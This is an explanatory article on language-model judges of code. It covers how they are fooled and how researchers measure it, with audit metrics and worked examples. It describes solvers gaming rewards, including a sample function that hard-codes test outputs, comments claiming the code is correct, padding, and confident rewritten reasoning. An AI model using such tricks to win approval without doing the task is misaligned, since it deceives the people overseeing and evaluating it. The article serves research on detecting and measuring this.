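# How language-model judges of code are fooled, and how to measure it

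## What a language-model judge of code does

A language-model judge of code is a large language model that receives a programming task and a proposed solution, and returns a verdict on whether the solution is correct or how good it is. The solution usually comes from another language model, the solver, which may write a single function or work as an agent, editing files and running commands across a whole codebase. Papers on training often call the solver the "policy". Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and it is recent in software engineering. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of it: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. More than half dealt with generated code.

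### Why tests are not enough

The obvious way to check a program is to run it. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in open-source Python projects, uses unit tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has some tests that fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed, and others that pass both before and after, which catch repairs that break something else. The solver's code must pass all of these tests, which the solver is not shown.

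But somebody has to write those tests and set up an environment to run them. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists this work among the main drawbacks of test-based scoring, along with its failure to measure readability and good practice. An earlier version of the review by He and colleagues gives training AI models and web scraping as examples of tasks for which tests are hard to write. Human reviewers can handle such cases, but they are slow and expensive.

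Where tests do exist, they can pass incorrect code and reject correct code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 problems. About one in five failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, from the Django web framework, the program had to convert a password to a string before passing it on. The official test used only passwords that were already strings, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The one-in-five figure is an estimate, since stronger tests can also reject correct code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that 53 of the 500 tasks had at first received problematic new tests, which Yu and colleagues revised or removed before counting the rejections.

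Excessive strictness is at least as well documented. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the task description, so valid solutions crashed before any test could run. The share for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model struggled with. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the supposed replacement, are also broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of that benchmark.

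A language-model judge is no better than a test at deciding whether code is correct. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to judge 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, was frequently wrong. That model is several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. A judge is useful mostly because it can return a verdict on any code, including code that nobody has written a test for.

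### What goes in and what comes out

Every judge receives the task and at least one candidate solution, usually with some statement of the criteria. Whoever sets up the judge then decides what else to include:

- a reference, meaning a known correct answer or a working implementation;
- the solver's explanation of its code;
- the solver's reasoning trace, the text in which it worked through the task;
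- the results of execution, such as error messages or test output;
- for an agent, the whole trajectory, which records its reasoning, its actions and what the environment returned.

The literature divides judges by whether they are given a reference. A reference-based judge compares the candidate with a known correct answer, while a reference-free judge has only the task and the candidate. The comparison is easy in school mathematics, because a problem has one final number. But a programming task has many correct solutions that look nothing alike, and He and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reference did not generally improve the judging of code. Reference-based judges can still be fooled. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), one of the reference-based mathematics judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems.

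The form of the output depends on how many candidates the judge sees. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an absolute score or label for one candidate, a preference between two, and a ranking of more than two. In a preference task from *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the judge sees a problem with two candidate unit tests and must pick the correct one. Wang and colleagues found that judges often changed their preference when the two responses swapped places.

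A yes-or-no verdict can also yield a score. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to answer YES if an agent had resolved an issue and NO if it had not. Their score is the probability the judge gave to YES divided by the sum of the probabilities of YES and NO. It lies between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns it back into acceptance or rejection.

### True and false positives

A judge can reject correct code or accept wrong code, and a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. The true-positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A judge that accepted everything would score 100% on both, so a high true-positive rate alone does not make a judge useful. Measuring either rate requires an independent way to tell which candidates are correct, such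 as unit tests that the judge never sees.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how good the solver is, as well as on the judge's false-positive rate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, write programs for recent problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and then judge its own programs without a reference. About 30% of the programs were correct, and the judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 programs, about 70 were wrong, and the judge accepted about 31 of those. It accepted about 58 programs in all, so more than half of the programs it accepted were wrong.

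### Four uses of a verdict

Benchmarks use a language-model judge for qualities that tests can't check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built at the coding company Cognition, that aims to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. Tests check the program's behaviour, and shell commands check that it builds. For qualities such as readability, a language model reviews the change against a written criterion, and the change passes if the model's score reaches a threshold. A mistake by the judge here distorts a score or a ranking but doesn't change the solver.

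In best-of-N selection, the solver makes N attempts at the same task and the judge picks one as the answer. Shum and colleagues' judge reads an agent's whole trajectory and executes nothing, but using it to pick from 32 attempts raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%.

The verdict can also serve as a reward in training, which shifts the solver's weights towards whatever the judge approves. This requires more of the judge than selection does. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their judge that were almost equally good at best-of-N selection. Training with the first as the reward improved the solver steadily, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Their explanation is that selection needs only a correct attempt at the top of the list, whereas training uses every score, including those of failed attempts. The second judge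 was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones, and its scores matched the actual chance of success less closely. Because the comparison covers only two judges, it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

Finally, a judge may look for cheating instead of correctness. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the judge receives a description of how the evaluator behaves and a list of ways to manipulate it, then scores each response from 0 to 10. The experimenters set a separate threshold for each judge and environment because judges use different parts of the scale. A positive here is a response flagged as cheating rather than one accepted as correct, so a false positive is an honest solution that the judge flags.

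### Why errors cost more under optimisation

Keeping whichever attempts a judge accepts selects for the judge's errors as well as for correct answers. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers in a fixed set. If a solver then makes sixteen attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and the judge's mistakes are independent of one another, the judge would accept at least one wrong answer 81% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on particular problems, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 10%.

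Zhou measured this on 120 LiveCodeBench problems with sixteen candidate programs each, using the same small model to write the programs and judge them. With one candidate per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed the hidden unit tests by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among sixteen, the gap grew to 58.8 points, but the chosen programs passed the tests only 29% of the time, compared with 27% with one candidate. Shum and colleagues got a real improvement from the same procedure, most likely because their judge had been trained on thousands of agent attempts labelled by execution and their solver was much stronger than Zhou's.

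Training goes further than selection because it changes the answers the solver produces. In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a judge supplies the scores, the solver learns from the judge's mistakes just as it learns from its correct verdicts.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way of doing this. The solver answers the same question several times, eight in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, and the judge assigns each answer a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so each answer is scored relative to the others. If the judge accepts six of the eight answers, each accepted answer scores about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that answer scores about 2.5. A wrong answer that is the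 only one the judge accepts on a hard problem therefore has a strong effect on the solver's training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used the same group size with reference-free judges of grade-school mathematics, and found that acceptance rose while the solver's accuracy on held-out problems stayed flat or fell.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question instead of numerical rewards. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Zhou sampled four answers to each question and paired one that the judge accepted with one that it rejected. When the judge had accepted a wrong answer and rejected a correct one, the pair trained the solver to avoid the correct answer.

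### Fooling the tests and fooling the judge

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting shortcuts to maximise reward without solving the intended task. For code, it takes two rather different forms, and one invented task can illustrate both. The solver must write a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and the tests check that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2 and `[5, 5, 4]` gives 4.

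A solver that knows the tests, or has worked them out from feedback, can fool them like this:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if xs == [5, 5, 4]:
        return 4
    return 0
```

A function that hard-codes the expected outputs can pass its unit tests without solving the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) counts hard-coding among the known ways of gaming unit-test rewards. A judge that reads the code has a fair chance of catching it. An agent with access to the test files can go further and rewrite the tests, a behaviour that Wu and Tang study. *COBALT* (2026) distinguishes this from a subtler case, in which the solver can change only its own program and alters correct code to satisfy a mistaken test.

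Fooling the judge looks more like this:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    # Sorting puts the largest value last,
    # so the second-largest sits just before it.
    ordered = sorted(xs)
    return ordered[-2]
```

The task asked for distinct values, but on `[5, 5, 4]` the function returns 5. The second test exposes the mistake, but a judge that only reads the code may well approve it, since the code is tidy and the comment sounds right. Zhou reports this type of error on LiveCodeBench, where the judge accepted cleanly structured programs that failed when executed. Judge hacking occurs when optimisation raises a judge's approval without a matching rise in correctness. The solver need not intend to deceive, because GRPO and DPO reinforce an accepted answer whether or not it is correct.

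## Measuring how far a judge is fooled

A judge's acceptance rate can rise because the solver is writing better code or because it is writing wrong code that the judge accepts, and the rate alone doesn't show which. A paired perturbation test holds correctness constant and changes something that should not affect the verdict. A hidden-check audit lets the solver change and separately measures whether its code is correct.

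### Changing one irrelevant feature

A paired perturbation test starts with candidate programs whose correctness is already known. The experimenter asks the judge for a verdict on each program and on a copy that differs only in an irrelevant feature. The two versions behave identically, so a systematic difference between the verdicts must come from that feature.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a test of how far judges are fooled, using human-written contest programs. They took 200 beginner-level problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They kept only incorrect solutions that ran and gave a wrong answer, because a program that doesn't compile is too easy to spot. They removed all the original comments, which might have affected the verdict, and then made their own changes, such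 as adding a comment that reads "correct code" or an unused function.

Results need to be reported separately for correct and incorrect programs, because averaging them can hide much of the effect. With GPT-4o as the judge, the "correct code" comment raised accuracy on correct Python programs from 84.7% to 92.2% and lowered it on incorrect ones from 63.1% to 51.0%. The true-positive rate therefore rose by 7.5 points and the false-positive rate by 12.1. The average accuracy across the two groups fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, a difference that would be easy to dismiss.

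A change in accuracy is also a net figure. If a comment turns ten rejections into acceptances and eight acceptances into rejections, the number of acceptances rises by only two, although eighteen verdicts have flipped. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change, counts all eighteen, but papers define the term in different ways. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), which tests judges of web-browsing agents, counts only flips from failure to success, as a share of the trajectories that the judge first called failures. The paper also reports the rise in the false-positive rate, both in percentage points and as a percentage of the starting rate. The rate rose by 7.5 points for o4-mini and 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the relative rises were 117% and 50%, because o4-mini started at about 6% and Claude at about 16%.

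Changing only one thing is harder with agents. *Gaming the Judge* first compared two live agents, one instructed to report problems plainly and the other to sound confident. But such instructions can also affect what an agent does next. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore took 800 finished trajectories and rewrote the reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. They rewrote the reasoning at each step using only information from that step and earlier ones.

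### Verdicts that change by themselves

Judges sometimes return different verdicts on identical inputs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on the same chatbot answers. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped 5–10%. The flips came from close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the study can't separate instability in the models from instability in the servers.

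The noise is greater at a temperature of 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times and found an average flip rate, the share of trials that depart from the most common verdict, of 13.6%. If that share is 14% for a given pair, two single runs would disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The two answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between trials, so part of the 13.6% may come from a preference for one position.

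A 5% flip rate after adding a comment would therefore be strong evidence that the comment affected Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it might be only noise. Evaluators can correct for this by also re-running the unchanged input and counting only the flips above that baseline rate. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. Moon and colleagues averaged three for the commercial models, which is enough to detect a shift of 12 points but may be too few for a shift of 2. Neither noise study is mainly about code, so the noise rates they report can't simply be subtracted from results like those of Moon and colleagues.

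### Auditing against a hidden check

A perturbation test covers only the features that somebody thought to try. Optimisation may find others, and a hidden-check audit can catch their effect without knowing what they are. It runs as follows:

1. Attach to each problem a check of correctness that neither the solver nor the judge will see.
2. Before any optimisation, sample answers and record both the judge's verdict and the result of the check.
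3. Optimise the solver using the judge's verdicts alone.
4. At intervals, sample fresh answers to problems outside the training set and record both again.

If acceptance has risen and correctness has not kept up, the difference is judge hacking. Zhou calls the correctness check a "hidden anchor". It was an exact match with the known final answer for mathematics and a set of unit tests for code. An automated search of every judge prompt found no leaked tests.

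*Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that hiding a test's text is not enough if the solver still learns whether its code passed. A hidden test from a public repository may also have been in the solver's training data, and a test written by the model that wrote the code may repeat the model's misreading of the task.

The judge has to stay fixed too. For *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang set each judge's threshold before training so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, and didn't change the threshold afterward. In self-play, where one model is both solver and judge, training can also change the judge, so Zhou also scored the new wrong answers with a frozen copy of the original judge.

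A solver's accuracy may stay flat because of the judge or because the training recipe is too weak to teach anything. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* includes a control in which the true answer supplied the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter solver gained 5.4 points in that control, so the judge caused its lack of progress when the judge supplied the reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter solver gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its lack of progress could be due to either the judge or the recipe.

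The measured gain in accuracy also depends on how the solver's answers are generated. Fifty steps of training against a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the accuracy of the larger solver's randomly sampled answers by 23 points. When the solver always chose the most probable next token, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The solver had mostly become more consistent in giving the answers it was already most likely to give, so an audit based only on sampled answers would have overstated how much mathematics it learned from the judge.

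### The gap and its ceiling

Zhou splits the acceptance rate into its parts. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts and EM (for "exact match") the share that are truly correct. If TPR and FPR stand for the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, then:

p = EM × TPR + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

p − EM = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × (1 − TPR)

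The first term is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Because the gap is the difference between them, the two kinds of error can cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. If 75% of answers are correct, the gap is zero, although the judge misjudges 15% of all answers. It overstates the accuracy of solvers that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of those that are right more often.

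The gap is at most 1 − EM, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. When p and EM come from the same answers, no result could violate this bound, so it isn't falsifiable, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The claim that can be tested is that 1 − EM before training limits the gap after training, and that holds only if training doesn't lower accuracy.

In Zhou's experiments, accuracy stayed roughly flat and the claim held. A solver that began with 20.9% of its answers correct had a ceiling of 79.1 points and ended with a gap of 73.5. With step-by-step reasoning, 83.6% of answers were correct at the start, the ceiling was 16.4 points, and the final gap was 8.6. But accuracy sometimes collapses, and the gap can then exceed the starting ceiling. In one setting of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the small solver fell from 33% correct to 2% while its judge, a 1-billion-parameter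 OLMo-2 model, came to accept practically everything, so the gap reached about 98 points against a starting ceiling of 67.

The ceiling shows only how large the gap can get. A solver that is usually right has a low ceiling because it gives few wrong answers that could fool the judge. A weaker solver has a higher ceiling, but its gap may not grow toward it. Zhou trained Gemma-3-12B five times from the same starting point, with a ceiling of about 76 points. In three runs the gap widened from 41 points to between 56 and 63, and in two it did not widen significantly. A low ceiling also doesn't mean that the judge is good. In the setting with 83.6% correct answers, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong ones after training.

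### Drift, discrimination and gap@k

Since the gap depends on the solver's accuracy, an audit should also track the judge's error rates. Drift is the change in FPR between two stages of optimisation. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* rescales drift into a "fooled fraction", (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR), which is the share of the possible rise in FPR that has occurred. An FPR that rises from 0.265 to 0.86 gives a fooled fraction of 0.81.

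FPR can drift upward even when nothing has gone wrong. If a solver learns to avoid its most obvious mistakes, the wrong answers that remain are harder to spot, so FPR rises. To rule this out, one needs to check that the number of wrong answers has stayed about the same, as Zhou did for the self-play results.

Discrimination is the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR), which medical statisticians call Youden's J. A judge that scores 1 is perfect, and one that scores 0 accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. FPR alone can be misleading because a judge can keep it low by rejecting almost everything. When Zhou gave Llama-3.1-8B a strict prompt for judging code, its FPR was 0, but its TPR was only 0.10. A balanced prompt raised its TPR to 0.97 but also raised its FPR to 0.92. Discrimination was 0.10 or less with both prompts, so Llama was close to useless with either.

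For best-of-N selection, the corresponding measure is gap@k, the rate at which the judge accepts its picks from k attempts minus the rate at which those picks pass the hidden check. Zhou averaged gap@k over every possible set of k from the 16 candidates for each problem, picking at random among the accepted candidates in each set.

Suppose the judge accepts 4 of the 16 candidates for a problem, and the only correct program is among those 4. With one attempt, the judge accepts 25% of the time and the program is correct 6% of the time, a gap of 19 points. With four attempts, the figures are 73% and 18%, a gap of 55 points. With all sixteen, they are 100% and 25%, a gap of 75 points.

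Selection has quadrupled both the true success rate and the gap here. Since gap@k can grow even when the true success rate improves, it should always be reported with the pass rate. Zhou's result was bad because the pass rate hardly moved.

### A worked example

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 are correct, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.45. These numbers are close to what Zhou measured for a small model judging its own LiveCodeBench programs. Now suppose optimisation makes the solver's wrong programs more persuasive. The solver still gets 300 right, but the judge's FPR rises to 0.90.

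| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 315 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| All programs accepted | 585 | 900 |
| Judge–truth gap | 28.5 points | 60 points |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 46% | 30% |
| Discrimination | 0.45 | 0 |

The solver is no better, even though the success rate measured by the judge climbs from 58.5% to 90%. The judge's approval no longer helps identify correct programs, since 30% of those it accepts are correct, the same as if they had been drawn at random.

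### Correcting the acceptance rate, and when that fails

If the judge's error rates are known, it seems possible to work backwards to the truth. Solving the first equation above for EM gives:

EM = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend using it for language-model judges and estimating TPR and FPR from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled.

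Before optimisation, the correction gives the true rate exactly, (0.585 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.30. After optimisation, using the old FPR, it gives (0.90 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 1.00. This would mean that every program is correct, which is further from the truth than the raw 90%.

Smaller drifts do damage as well. If FPR has risen only to 0.60, the judge accepts 69% of programs and the old correction turns that into 53%. As long as TPR stays the same, the size of the error is:

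(1 − EM) × drift / (old TPR − old FPR)

The formula converts drift into an apparent gain in accuracy, and magnifies it when the judge was weak to begin with.

Lee and colleagues state that their method assumes the judge behaves the same way towards correct answers in the calibration set and the test set, and likewise towards wrong ones, though the share of correct answers may differ. They defend this assumption by pointing out that both sets use the same judge and prompt. But FPR depends on the wrong answers as much as on the judge, and optimisation changes the wrong answers.

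The assumption can fail even without optimisation, because two solvers make different mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero.

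A solver in training is in effect a new model at every checkpoint, so correcting its scores requires re-measuring the judge's error rates on its current answers. Even then, the correction may fail. In the worked example, the new FPR gives (0.90 − 0.90) / (0.90 − 0.90), which is undefined. The judge's true and false positive rates are equal, so its verdicts carry no information about accuracy. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a related failure in a judge that screened transaction agents for defects. In one setting, the judge flagged nothing, so reweighting its flags could not show how many defects there were.

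Fiedler found another estimator, PPI++, more dependable. It starts from the true accuracy of a labelled sample of the solver's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust that figure. As the judge's discrimination falls, the adjustment shrinks towards zero and the estimate depends increasingly on the labelled sample. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

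### Errors in the measurement itself

The hidden check can also be wrong. When unit tests are incomplete, some wrong programs count as correct, which inflates EM and makes the gap look smaller than it is. A judge that rightly rejects such a program is also marked down for a false rejection. The effect varies by benchmark, and LiveCodeBench's tests seem much more thorough than SWE-bench Verified's. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% for its tests in a sample of 101, and found 4 wrong repairs among 216 that had passed. If 6.5% of passing programs are wrong and 30% of programs pass, EM is off by about two points, which is too little to explain a gap of nearly 30.

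Overly strict tests have the opposite effect. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this when they strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests. They generated variants of the official solution and loosened any test that rejected an equivalent one. Three language models voted on which variants were equivalent, so the strengthened tests depend partly on language-model judgement. The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an early repair benchmark in which the patched PHP interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed.

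Optimisation can cause parsing mistakes, which look exactly like drift. In some runs of *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the solvers stopped putting the marker "####" before the final answer, so the program that extracted answers had to guess. A check of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the parser had marked wrong found 17 parser errors. At 5.7%, these are too few to overturn the main result, but 12 of the 17 came from a single pairing of solver and judge.

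Verdicts also need to be parsed. In an early version of Ayyagari's experiment, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable, until the experimenter forced the judge to answer in a fixed format. The result also depends on how unreadable or missing items are counted. Zhou's LiveCodeBench gap for a single attempt is 27.5 points if only readable verdicts count and 20 points over all candidates. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where 32% of final answers were unreadable, the gap was 14.3 points on the readable, complete answers and 9.0 points if every unreadable or cut-off answer counted as a rejection.

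Small samples also make the accuracy estimate imprecise. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled answers narrow the confidence interval for accuracy to less than 10 points. That example is favourable because the judge's acceptance rate equals its FPR, so the estimate is zero and the interval loses its lower half. Applying their variance formula to the worked example, with 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for calibration, gives an estimate of roughly 30% plus or minus 17 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from FPR, so further labels should go mainly to wrong programs.

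The audit set can also be too small. Zhou ran many of the experiments on 128 questions, on which the main solver scored 30.5%. The same solver scored 20.9% on the full set of 1,319 questions, a difference that moves the ceiling by almost ten points.

More questions don't make up for too few training runs. An experimenter who had done only one of Zhou's five Gemma runs would have had a two-in-five chance of concluding that nothing happens. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* has two to four runs per pairing of solver and judge, and their results can differ widely. With the small solver and the strongest judge, one run reached a fooled fraction of one half at step 119, while another had not reached it after 250 steps.

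Finally, researchers often choose a judge by its accuracy or F1 score on a fixed set of answers, but neither score shows how well the judge would resist manipulation. Accuracy can be a poor guide even to ordinary judging. In the worked example, the judge classifies 65.5% of programs correctly before optimisation, while a judge that rejected everything would classify 70% correctly. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers accepted, so it at least penalises blanket rejection. But most of the nine judges in *Gaming the Judge* had similar F1 scores on the original trajectories, yet their false-positive rates rose by very different amounts once the reasoning had been rewritten.

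## Surface features and empty answers that change a verdict

A judge of code should ignore anything that doesn't affect what the program does, such as comments or variable names, and detect anything that stops the program from running. Experiments on finished answers have found both kinds of failure, even though no solver was trained to exploit the judge.

### Six changes that leave the program's behaviour alone

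Moon and colleagues made six changes to their human-written contest programs, which were in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Four of the changes each added a comment that either declared the code correct, credited it to an expert, attributed it to a beginner, or misdescribed its purpose. The fifth replaced every variable name with a random string of 24 letters, and the sixth added a function that the program never called. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The version published in March 2026 adds two sizes of CodeLlama.

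The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs that the judges accepted. Each figure is an average of the published results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Llama, over every language except Go.

| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comment declaring the code correct | +15.0 | +15.3 |
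| Comment crediting an expert | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Comment attributing it to a beginner | −5.4 | −4.3 |
| Comment misdescribing the task | −20.9 | −10.6 |
| Random variable names | +2.6 | +6.4 |
| One unused function | −0.9 | +1.3 |

The comment declaring the code correct had a large effect on every judge, and the largest on Llama. With Python programs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama went from accepting 49% of the correct ones to 83%, and from 17% of the wrong ones to 42%. On average, though, acceptance of correct and wrong programs rose by nearly the same amount, so the judges became more lenient without getting worse at telling the two apart. A ranking based on their verdicts might hardly change if every candidate carried the comment, but if only one solver's code carried it, that solver would gain about 15 points without writing better code.

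Comments that misdescribed the task, by contrast, reduced the judges' discrimination between correct and incorrect programs by about 10 points. The judges rejected many correct programs, presumably because they compared the code with the comment instead of the task. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Such a comment does little to help a solver gain approval, but an honest solver with an outdated or careless comment could lose credit for working code. Planting instructions to the judge in the submitted text can win approval, and Al Masoud and colleagues review successful attacks of this kind.

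The smaller effects were less uniform. The beginner comment pushed verdicts towards rejection in 95% of the combinations of judge, language and correctness, and the random names pushed them towards acceptance in 80%. The expert comment's effect averaged out to zero because it made GPT-4o and Gemini slightly more lenient and Claude and Llama slightly stricter. Some of these shifts were only a point or two and could easily be noise.

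The choice of programming language made almost no difference, with the average shift in accuracy ranging from 7.4 points in C++ to 8.0 in Python. Larger models weren't reliably harder to sway. The misdescribed task shifted accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 11.7 for the 8-billion one. The claim of correctness, however, shifted the smaller Llama's accuracy more, by 28.7 points compared with 24.7 for the larger one.

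### Longer names, padding and tests that nobody runs

Moon and colleagues followed up three of these results with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. They first varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 characters. One-character names made the judge stricter than with the original code. Names of two or more characters made it more lenient towards both correct and incorrect programs, and the effect grew with length.

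The same happened when programs were padded with unused functions. Adding one had no consistent effect across judges, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 89.3% and of wrong programs from 36.5% to 53.4%. The padded programs were five to six times as long as the originals. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity, since the added functions increase both.

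As a remedy, the third follow-up prompted the judge to write test cases first and then assess the code against them. Only the prompt changed, so the judge had to predict what the program would do on each test without running it. With this prompt, the misdescribed task lowered accuracy on correct programs by 3.3 points, down from 10.8. The prompt helped much less against the claim of correctness, which still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points (8.4 before) and of wrong ones by 6.7 (11.7 before).

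The new prompt also made the judge worse at assessing unaltered programs. It accepted 63.8% of correct programs, down from 79.7%, but its acceptance of wrong ones fell only from 36.5% to 30.3%. Discrimination therefore dropped from 0.43 to about 0.34. An evaluator who looked only at the smaller shifts would think the new prompt was an improvement.

### Newer judges and the way candidates are presented

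All the commercial judges in that study date from 2024 or early 2025, before most judges were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *CodeJudgeBench* covers 26 judges, many of them reasoning models from 2025. It contains 5,352 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate, built from LiveCodeBench problems: 2,103 pairs of programs, 2,409 pairs of repairs to a broken program, and 840 pairs of unit tests. Each judge had to choose the better candidate in every pair twice, once in each order, so guessing would score 50%.

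Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 82.0% on programs, 84.9% on repairs and 79.5% on unit tests. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 79.9%, and the best open model, QwQ-32B, averaged 76.4%. Non-reasoning models did little better than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Moon and colleagues' judges, averaged 59.1%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6%, about nine points more than Self-Taught-70B, a model nearly nine times as large that Meta had trained specifically for judging.

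These averages include a group of hard pairs on which most judges did worse than chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct program in 72.6% of the easy pairs and 43.9% of the hard ones. The benchmark sorts pairs by how many of the strongest judges got them right, which guarantees those judges low scores on the hard pairs. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far from the strongest, so its low score suggests that a wrong program that misleads one judge is likely to mislead another.

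Swapping the order of the two candidates changed accuracy by up to 14 points. On all three tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second candidate, while Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first and the correct repair second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. A preference for one position does the most harm when a judge has to make several comparisons in a row. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B scored about the same on single pairs of programs (72.9% and 72.4%). When the judge had to prefer a correct program written by Gemini 2.5 Pro to every wrong one for the same problem, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. *CodeJudgeBench* attributes this gap to AceReason's stronger position preference.

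Scoring each candidate separately would avoid the problem of order, but it produced many ties. Asked to rate programs from 1 to 5, most of the ten judges tested gave the correct and the wrong program the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B tied on 46.6% of pairs, scored the correct program higher on 46.1%, and scored the wrong one higher on 7.3%. A difference between two scores on this scale is therefore informative.

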